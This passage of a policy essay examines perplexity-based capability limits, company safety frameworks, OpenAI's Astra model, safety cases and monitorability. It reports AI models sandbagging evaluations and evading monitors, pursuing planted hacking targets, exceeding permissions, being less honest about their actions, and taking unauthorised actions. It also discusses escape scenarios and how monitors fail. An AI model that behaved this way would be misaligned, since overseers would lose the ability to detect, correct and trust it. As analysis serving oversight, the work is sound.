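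But the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover models with that ability, and each reduction would extend the law to smaller developers. Both laws provide for reviewing their thresholds, but a review can easily take longer than a new training method takes to spread.

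The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee known as Tenobrus, speaking personally, who prefers perplexity to compute alone because he or she thinks more efficient use of compute accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Effective compute, the unit in Anthropic's first safety policy, is meant to account for efficiency, but somebody has to estimate how much each new method contributed. Perplexity, a measure of prediction loss, avoids that step because it reflects the combined effect of compute and methods.

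### Cross-entropy loss and perplexity

During pretraining, a language model reads some text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Testers can check these predictions on held-out data, meaning text that the developer kept out of training. Cross-entropy loss is the average surprise at the tokens that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens in the test, and p is the probability the model gave to the actual token xᵢ after reading the ones before it. Perplexity is eᴸ, as *understanding perplexity in language model evaluation* explains. Suppose a test has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Its loss is (ln 2 + ln 8)/2 = ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

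OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss. Converting it back to perplexity requires knowing the base of the logarithm. The formula above and most machine-learning software use natural logarithms, which would make GPT-3.5's figure of 0.99 a perplexity of e^0.99, or about 2.69. If the figure were in bits (base 2), the perplexity would be 2^0.99, or about 1.99. The conversions below assume natural logarithms.

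Loss falls fairly smoothly as models grow, so developers can forecast it from smaller runs. In *the weighted perplexity benchmark tokenizer normalized*, a curve fitted to 13 models implies that doubling the number of parameters reduces perplexity by about 19%, after a correction for how the models divide text into tokens. A developer could therefore estimate before training whether a planned model is likely to cross a limit, and check the estimate during training.

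### Pachocki's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for a shared measure of this type in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. He describes pretraining as building a compressor. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space, because it needs to record only what it failed to predict. In his account, pretraining creates a model's latent abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring them out. OpenAI has tracked pretraining for years by measuring perplexity on held-out data.

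| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4: productive use of written reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
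| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

The typical probability is a geometric mean, equal to one divided by the perplexity. The improvements look small, but any decent model can predict many of the tokens in a computer program, such as closing brackets. So a small change in the average can reflect a much larger improvement on the difficult tokens.

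Mathematics is Pachocki's example of how suddenly abilities can appear. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for over a year. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the breakthroughs began after the company upgraded to a model at about 0.76, with answers arriving one after another. Pachocki thinks research on AI itself could speed up just as suddenly, with many fundamental advances in pretraining arriving in quick succession "as soon as 2027". He expects AI to speed up safety research too, but probably not enough to keep pace.

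He therefore proposes that developers share limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then agree on a new limit and a condition for passing it.

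Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he did not propose that range as a limit. He set neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also did not say what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

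Perplexity is appealing partly because it should remain informative after particular benchmarks have become too easy, and it would work the same way however much of the research AI was doing. But the evidence linking scores to abilities comes from a short series of models from one company, OpenAI, which matched the abilities to the scores afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki agrees that this was not clear in advance. A limit at 0.70 would be a precaution against unknown abilities, so developers couldn't justify that exact number by pointing to a particular danger.

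### Different tokens and different data

Companies divide text into tokens in different ways, so two models that predict equally well can get different scores. Suppose two models have the same total loss, 990, on the same file. If one company's tokenizer (the software that divides the text) produces 1,000 tokens and the other's produces 1,300 shorter ones, the losses per token are 0.99 and 0.76. On OpenAI's scale, a difference of that size separates GPT-3.5 from the model that began solving open mathematical problems.

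Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit. In *the weighted perplexity benchmark tokenizer normalized*, correcting for such tokenizer differences changed some models' perplexity by more than 20%.

A simple solution is to divide the total loss by the number of characters or bytes in the file. If the file in the example has 4,000 characters, both models score 0.2475 per character. Companies would only have to agree on the unit.

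Differences in data are harder to correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI's figures come from a fixed snapshot of its own code. Rivals can't run this test unless OpenAI gives them the code. Even then, OpenAI's models might have an advantage, because their training data could include other work by the same programmers. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small, which makes it harder to tell a real difference of 0.02 from chance. The range that Pachocki singles out is 0.02 wide.

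A score on code may also be a poor guide to other subjects. Pachocki says it poorly reflects the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) objects to assuming that perplexity on one kind of text extends to others, and introduces a benchmark covering more than 500 domains. If a company trained a model mainly on biology papers, the model's score on code might stay well above a limit while it acquired the knowledge that most worries biosecurity experts.

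The choice of text seems to matter less for following the general trend. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared perplexity with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and got similar results with code, web text and miscellaneous pretraining data. The comparison used general-purpose models with openly available weights. A specialised model, or one that a company designed to avoid a limit, could behave differently.

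### Gains that perplexity misses

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 can do far more. Mowshowitz infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and perplexity fell substantially from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. If OpenAI had promised in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's score, it could still have built GPT-5.2.

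Pachocki acknowledges that writing out a chain of reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. His account of latent abilities partly answers this problem, since GPT-4 could already reason this way to some extent and OpenAI trained later models to do it better. On this view, perplexity indicates how much ability post-training might eventually bring out. But it is a poor guide to when that will happen, and a regulator that allowed a model at 0.80 would be accepting every later method of improving it.

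Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If the leading models gained 10 points on the index in a year, models held at a constant perplexity would still gain about 5. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result applies to the leading closed models.

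There is good reason to doubt that a cap on pre-training would halve the pace of progress. Ivanov measured companies that were free to improve both stages of training. Under a cap, they would probably move researchers and computers into post-training, and progress there could speed up. Halving the pace would be a substantial slowdown, perhaps enough for someone who wants pacing. But a gate is supposed to stop models from gaining ability while their developers wait for permission to proceed, and halving the pace would not do that.

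### Is the flat stretch real?

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph, with its long plateau and recent steep fall, is an artefact of the company's measurement method. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The two tokenizers, cl100k and o200k, are named after their vocabularies of roughly 100,000 and 200,000 tokens. A larger vocabulary usually covers the same text in fewer, longer tokens, and each longer token is harder to predict. An uncorrected change of tokenizer would therefore make the newer models look worse than they were, and pretraining would have improved more between 2023 and 2025 than the graph's plateau suggests.

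This would weaken the claim that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026, unless something else about the measurement changed then. OpenAI attributes the fall mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automated research. Publishing each model's loss per character, with a margin of error, would help greatly to settle the question.

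### Gaming a limit

A developer close to a limit would want its model to appear worse at prediction. Switching to a tokenizer with longer tokens would raise the loss per token without making the model less capable. If the developer knew what text was in the test, it could leave similar material out of pretraining and later teach the model the skills it would have learned from that material.

A developer could also comply with the rule but defeat much of its purpose by stopping pretraining just short of the limit and using the remaining compute for post-training. Or it could relabel the last part of pretraining. Pachocki concedes that new methods can blur the distinction between the phases, so a rule that covers only the "base model" would need to define when a base model is finished.

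Measuring loss per character would prevent developers from manipulating the score through their choice of tokenizer, and keeping the test text secret would make selective training harder. Neither would detect gains from post-training. To measure those, testers have to examine the finished model.

### OpenAI's reply

Pachocki includes much of this criticism in his own essay. As Mint's *Explained* reports, he lists four weaknesses:

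- Developers train and test on different data, which makes their results hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about.
- It misses advances outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low the loss can go.

The last weakness affects how far apart successive limits should be. Some of what programmers write is arbitrary, such as the name of a variable, so even a perfect predictor would sometimes be wrong. Suppose the lowest achievable loss, or floor, is 0.60. Lowering the loss from 0.99 to 0.97 removes about 5% of the avoidable loss, while lowering it from 0.70 to 0.68 removes 20%. If the floor is 0.40, the second step removes only about 7%. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. Evenly spaced limits could therefore allow larger and larger increases in ability, and nobody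 could say how much larger without knowing the floor.

His answer to the blind spots is to use perplexity together with other measurements, and OpenAI repeated this in a statement on 30 November. This is a fair reply to anyone who accuses the company of reducing intelligence to one number, but it brings back the problems of task batteries, which the single measure was supposed to avoid. The companies would have to decide in advance what to do if a model's perplexity was well short of the limit but the model did alarmingly well on a hacking test.

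### Responses from other developers

Sam Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. He hoped the measure would contribute to the safety standards that leading companies had agreed to develop under a White House accord. Ajeya Cotra of METR described perplexity as a natural metric for setting limits and hoped other companies would publish their figures.

No other leading laboratory had published comparable figures when Hindustan Times covered the proposal. Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations, according to Mowshowitz, who complains that it has not named a specific alternative. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind say that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief says that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable.

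The DeepMind researchers' point is correct, but it is a stronger objection to using perplexity as a measure of quality than to using it as a warning sign. A model that is very good at predicting the false statements people often write may still be dangerous. The difficulty of comparing models is a more serious problem for a common limit, because a company that suspects the measure favours its rivals has a reason to refuse it.

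Mowshowitz wants every company to start by publishing its scores, even if they can't yet be compared with rivals' scores, because a change between models of the same family is already informative. Companies could do this without agreeing on a tokenizer or a limit. But publishing the scores shows competitors how quickly a company's pretraining is improving, which is why OpenAI hesitated. A confidential report to an outside evaluator would give away less, but the public would have to trust the evaluator's account of it.

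### What a usable measure would need

Regulators could still use compute to decide which developers have to take part, since they can estimate it before a model exists. Loss would then show how a training run was progressing, and tests of the finished model would show what post-training had added.

The companies would need a shared set of held-out text that covered several fields and was large enough for a difference of 0.02 in loss to be meaningful. The text should be recent and secret, because text that has been on the internet for years is probably in somebody's training data. They would have to replace it regularly, and score old and new models on both versions so that a change in the text wasn't mistaken for a change in ability. They would also have to report loss per character or per byte.

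An independent tester should hold the data and run the test. The tester would need the probabilities that each model assigns to the text, but wouldn't have to take a copy of the weights off site. The embedded evaluators Amodei has proposed could do this inside each company, at points in training fixed beforehand. They could also check that the model they were given was the one the company was training.

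Correcting for post-training is the hardest part. One option is to tighten the perplexity limit each year using estimates like Ivanov's, but his interval runs from 35% to 75%, so the adjustment would be rough. Another is for the tester to give every base model the same short course of post-training and the same tasks. This would be fairer between companies and would give some warning before the model was finished. It would still underestimate the models of any developer whose own methods were better, so the tester would have to examine the finished model as well. If perplexity and the task results disagreed, whichever showed greater ability should decide whether the developer had reached the limit, because companies given the choice would have an incentive to pick the lower result.

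## Deciding what must be shown before the next step

A shared measure would let rival developers tell when one of them had reached a limit, but they would still have to agree on what that developer must show before going further. A complete gate has five parts: a threshold, the safeguards a developer needs once a model reaches it, evidence that those safeguards work, someone who decides, and a consequence if the evidence falls short. One weak part can undermine the rest. For example, a company could define dangerous hacking ability precisely and require excellent security, but the gate would still be ineffective if the chief executive could approve a model regardless of the test results.

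### The Seoul commitments

The closest thing to an industry-wide rule for when to stop is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which 16 companies signed in May 2024 and more organisations joined later. Each signatory agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable. If it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model, so the commitment covers training as well as release.

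Each company chooses its own thresholds, safeguards and tests. Tech Monitor reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said governments would "obviously" have to add regulation. An earlier commitment had already given some reason for doubt. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* recalls that four major developers had agreed at a previous summit to let outsiders test their systems before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. A broken promise about intolerable risk would be much harder for outsiders to notice than a failure to provide access, because the company decides what "intolerable" means.

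### How the companies' frameworks compare

The large developers state these conditions in their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared earlier versions of three frameworks and found conditions for halting both development and deployment in each. The versions below differ more, especially on what happens after a failure. The entries on Google DeepMind, and on who decides at Anthropic, draw on *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the 2025 policies.

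| Part of the gate | Anthropic (2026) | OpenAI (2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | For AI research: AI makes two years of progress possible in one | High and Critical levels in three areas | Alert thresholds for dangerous abilities |
| Safeguards | For AI research: models that are harder to steal, and monitoring of all AI development | Protection against theft, misuse and misaligned behaviour | A response plan, once a model reaches an alert threshold |
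| Evidence | Published risk reports | One report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards | Test results and the response plan |
| Who decides | The company; in 2025, high-risk cases went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal group, with oversight by a board committee | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council |
| On failure | No promise to pause without a significant lead over competitors | No release at High; a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The councils have to approve the response plan |

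Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, is the most independent of the decision-makers in the table, but it is still part of the company's governance.

The standard in the evidence row is also weaker than it looks. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gives no number or level of confidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, says the document "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance. Some vagueness is unavoidable, since nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophe from a handful of tests. But a company could commit to minimum results for particular safeguards, and publish those minimums before it tests the model.

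### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The three areas in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework rates a model High if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

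In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, for instance by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then protect the model from theft, guard against misuse before releasing it, and guard against misaligned behaviour before its own staff use it on a large scale. A model counts as Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (ones the software's makers don't yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. High mainly restricts release, but Critical also restricts training, because OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

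OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

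OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Since the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. These flaws had only become public between June and August. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that were not publicly known. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. This is good evidence for the rating, because the targets were real software and several kinds of test supported it.

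### Was the evidence on safeguards good enough?

OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient was less direct. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰).

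Real attempts aren't independent, and refusals were only one layer of protection. OpenAI also used classifiers to detect misuse, applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky, and gave the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these protections could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Together they may well have been enough. But although OpenAI's framework calls for a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard, the company's announcement didn't give the level Astra had to reach. Readers could see that Astra was better than its predecessor, but they couldn't conclude from this that it was safe enough, because it was also much better at hacking.

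OpenAI also tested whether the model would misbehave on its own. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but a model that recognised the trap would produce the same result.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on how strictly one reads the promise. OpenAI stopped a good deal of training in August, but continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run for future versions on 28 August, four days before announcing the Critical rating. Read strictly, the promise required OpenAI to stop all development until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that it specified one in August, when it set new requirements for isolation and monitoring, and that until September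 it only suspected that Astra was Critical. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on a loose rule, because a company can "specify" safeguards by writing them down, and OpenAI itself judged whether these were adequate.

The framework's first version, from December 2023, was stricter here. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that OpenAI had to stop developing any model still rated Critical after mitigation until its rating fell to High. OpenAI could not have resumed development just by writing down better safeguards, because the safeguards had to lower the rating.

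### Has OpenAI revised the framework?

In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that a rewrite was under way. But no new version seems to have appeared before Astra's release or by early December.

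In May, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. It keeps the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

OpenAI has changed its practice more than its framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet be confident of the model's alignment, and it now trains its leading models without live internet access. Once a model is deployed internally, employees need it to reach the company's code and other systems, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and on limits to what the model may do. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of the same post,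 describes a "Control Room" that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after tests showed it was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its permissions. But the company hoped to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Cancelling the release did not prevent further development.

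It is still unclear how independent these reviews are. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, makes recommendations that senior management can reject. In November the company wrote only that decisions about moving to the next stage "may be reviewed" with this group. A firm rule would specify which decisions the group must review.

### Safety cases for training runs

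A safety case has to explain why a model is safe, which passing a set of tests doesn't do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because a model that is safe in a sealed laboratory may not be safe on the internet. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats them as a way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough, including for use inside the company.

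OpenAI applied the idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should fix training tasks that reward cheating and track whether models recognise tests. They should also use partly trained models to attack their own sandboxes and find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. A monitor should be able to alert staff and pause a run automatically.

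A simple safety case for a training run might have this structure:

- **Main claim:** the run is very unlikely to harm anyone outside the company.
- **Alignment:** the model will rarely try to break out. The evidence is its behaviour in earlier runs and in tests with planted temptations.
- **Containment:** if it tries, it will usually fail. The evidence is a series of attacks on the sandbox by strong models.
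- **Monitoring:** if it gets out, staff will notice and stop it in time. The evidence is a drill with simulated escapes.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model makes a serious attempt to escape during the run, a 5% chance that the attempt defeats the sandbox, and a 20% chance that the monitors miss it. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain. If the failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or one in 1,000. But a model clever enough to break the sandbox is probably also better at avoiding the monitors. If the monitors miss 80% of the attempts that defeat the sandbox, the risk rises to one in 250. Someone reviewing a safety case should therefore look hardest at whether the protections could fail together.

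Who approves the run also matters. Mowshowitz's outline of the guidelines names the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and includes a step for staff to record dissents. He would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that approval doesn't rest with one level of management. He would also count any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if the safeguards stopped it. That seems right, because a blocked escape reveals an alignment failure that the next sandbox might not contain.

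OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level. Mowshowitz thinks even the full list would fall short for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that a list of risks leaves out whatever its writers failed to imagine, such as the message board in the Hugging Face attack. A safety case can still improve on a list of passed tests, because the developer must state assumptions that a critic can challenge.

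### OpenAI's two principles

On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles for standards that all leading developers would share. The first would set evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI argues that something vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if perfectly aligned. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

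The limit on a model's capability relative to people goes well beyond the Preparedness Framework, because it could rule out building a model even with excellent safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and human abilities grew. But OpenAI has not said how to measure the gap between a model and people, and its preferred measure, perplexity, includes no human baseline.

OpenAI wants the condition for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Monitorability is how reliably overseers can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without writing its plan down.

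OpenAI's results give the condition some urgency. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being noticed, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI had no evidence that the model hid messages inside ordinary text, so the problem may mostly affect tasks that need little reasoning.

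This makes the good results on Astra's alignment harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or the monitors may have missed more of its misbehaviour. Better behaviour is the more likely explanation for much of the drop, since Astra also did well when testers planted temptations and watched what it did.

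### What would count as evidence of monitorability?

The most direct evidence would come from telling a model to sabotage a task without getting caught, then recording how often the monitors noticed. Testers could also search records of the model's actions for rule-breaking and check whether its reasoning had revealed it. Finally, they could ask the model to keep a particular thought out of its reasoning while it solved a hard problem. If it couldn't, that would suggest its reasoning is harder to fake.

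A developer should also show that it doesn't rely only on a model's written reasoning to monitor it. OpenAI's newer monitoring system starts with detectors that inspect activity inside the model, then passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The company estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Its safety staff recognise that they need ways to audit alignment that don't depend on the model's written reasoning.

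A monitor's high catch rate means little unless its false alarm rate is also known. Suppose a model takes a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and a monitor catches nine of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, staff will face about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only about one alert in 112 will be real. OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't rule out a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. At 42 alerts an hour, they would either constantly pause harmless work or start to dismiss alerts too quickly. A useful condition would therefore specify both rates and how fast staff must respond.

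Developers would also have to agree on whether to measure what a model can hide or what it hides in ordinary use. Astra could evade monitors when told to, but OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to break safety rules. It would count as a regression under a worst-case test but might pass a test of ordinary behaviour. The worst-case test is the better basis for a gate, because monitoring is there to catch a model whose alignment has failed, and a test that relies on good alignment leaves out that case.

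OpenAI has not specified any of this, or said where the first limit should be or who would check compliance. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it also did not say what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. OpenAI has not said whether a model must meet a fixed standard of monitorability or only be as monitorable as its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra would have failed a rule that allowed no decline. A fixed standard would be safer, since small declines could otherwise add up, but somebody would have to justify the threshold.

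Requiring monitorability also wouldn't stop thieves from copying a model and running it without monitors. And developers trying to meet the requirement could make a model harder to monitor by training its reasoning to look harmless. A rule would therefore have to restrict how developers train the reasoning, as well as set a monitorability score that the model must reach.

### Companies that set their own conditions

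Critics' most serious objection to all these schemes is that the companies write the conditions, judge whether they have met them, and can change them when they become inconvenient.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, examined Anthropic's first policy and found no rigorous justification for its numerical thresholds. She also pointed out that a group of models, or a model built into a larger system, could cause a catastrophe that a rule for single models would miss. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, saying it didn't fit the definition of severe harm and needed solutions at the level of society. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced, since the framework's first version had rated as Critical the ability to persuade almost anyone to act against their interests.

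Kasirzadeh wanted a way to hold a developer accountable if it wrongly rated a dangerous model as safe. OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing if the company decides a release warrants it and testers are available. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, said that outside testers can find faults but can't by themselves change a company's behaviour. Without a duty to fix what they find and a clear division of responsibilities, evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise".

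In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. This gave critics their clearest example of a developer revising its commitments. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

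The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones keep going, and it loses some of its influence over them. Amodei makes a broader version of this argument in his November essay, where he describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to act on its principles.

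Transformer described the new policy more bluntly in the title of its article, *The end of voluntary pauses*. Requiring a pause only from a company with a significant lead fails when competition is closest. If two companies are level and both have inadequate safeguards, neither has to pause, although this is when each is most tempted to cut corners. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also argues that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence by racing itself. He considers even its standards "woefully inadequate", and says that a company can set a good example from second place.

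Anthropic is probably right that pausing alone would sometimes achieve little. But its earlier pledge was valuable largely because it applied even when stopping would hurt the company, and by removing it, Anthropic showed rivals that they can't count on one another's promises. OpenAI's framework also makes an exception for competition, but a narrower one. The company may lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI would still decide for itself whether it had met most of these conditions, but outsiders would at least know that it had used the exception.

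There are good reasons to let companies revise their rules. They learn things that nobody knew when they wrote the first versions, and some revisions make the rules stricter. The same commentary that criticised OpenAI's 2025 framework for lacking assurance praised it for taking misalignment during internal use more seriously. In August 2026 OpenAI went beyond its written rules by requiring far more monitoring. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said staff would have to wait as long as it took to bring training runs up to the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

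These examples show that a company can hold itself to a demanding standard while its leaders want to, but a binding gate has to work even when they don't. Companies could give public notice before weakening a condition, and apply the old version to models already in training. OpenAI (2026) did something similar on a small scale when it updated some of its alignment tests after Astra's release, adding a dated note to the model's safety report and publishing results on the updated tests. Companies should be at least as open when they change a threshold.

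## Waiting periods and pauses in practice

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their own work over safety concerns, which provides some evidence of how developers behave when they decide not to continue. Most of the pauses followed incidents in which models took unauthorised actions or gained unauthorised access. In every case, the company itself judged when it could resume.

| Stop | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming | How long |
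|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model, before July | Unwanted actions during internal use | Staff access to the model | Work on its training and safeguards | New safeguards catch earlier failures in a replay | Not published; limited access returned some weeks before 20 July |
| OpenAI's pause of reinforcement learning, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack, and early signs that Astra might be Critical | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Smaller runs and tests, other research, customer products | Better isolation and monitoring, more evidence of alignment | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run |
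| OpenAI's restriction on Astra, from 7 August | A possible Critical rating in cybersecurity | Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Work that met the rules | Each job moves to a system that meets the rules | Varied by job; release on 3 September |
| Anthropic's pause of tests and training environments, disclosed 31 August | Incidents it had disclosed in July | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models; higher-risk training environments | Training outside those environments | New monitoring, manual review, rules for outside testers | Several weeks; longer for some environments |
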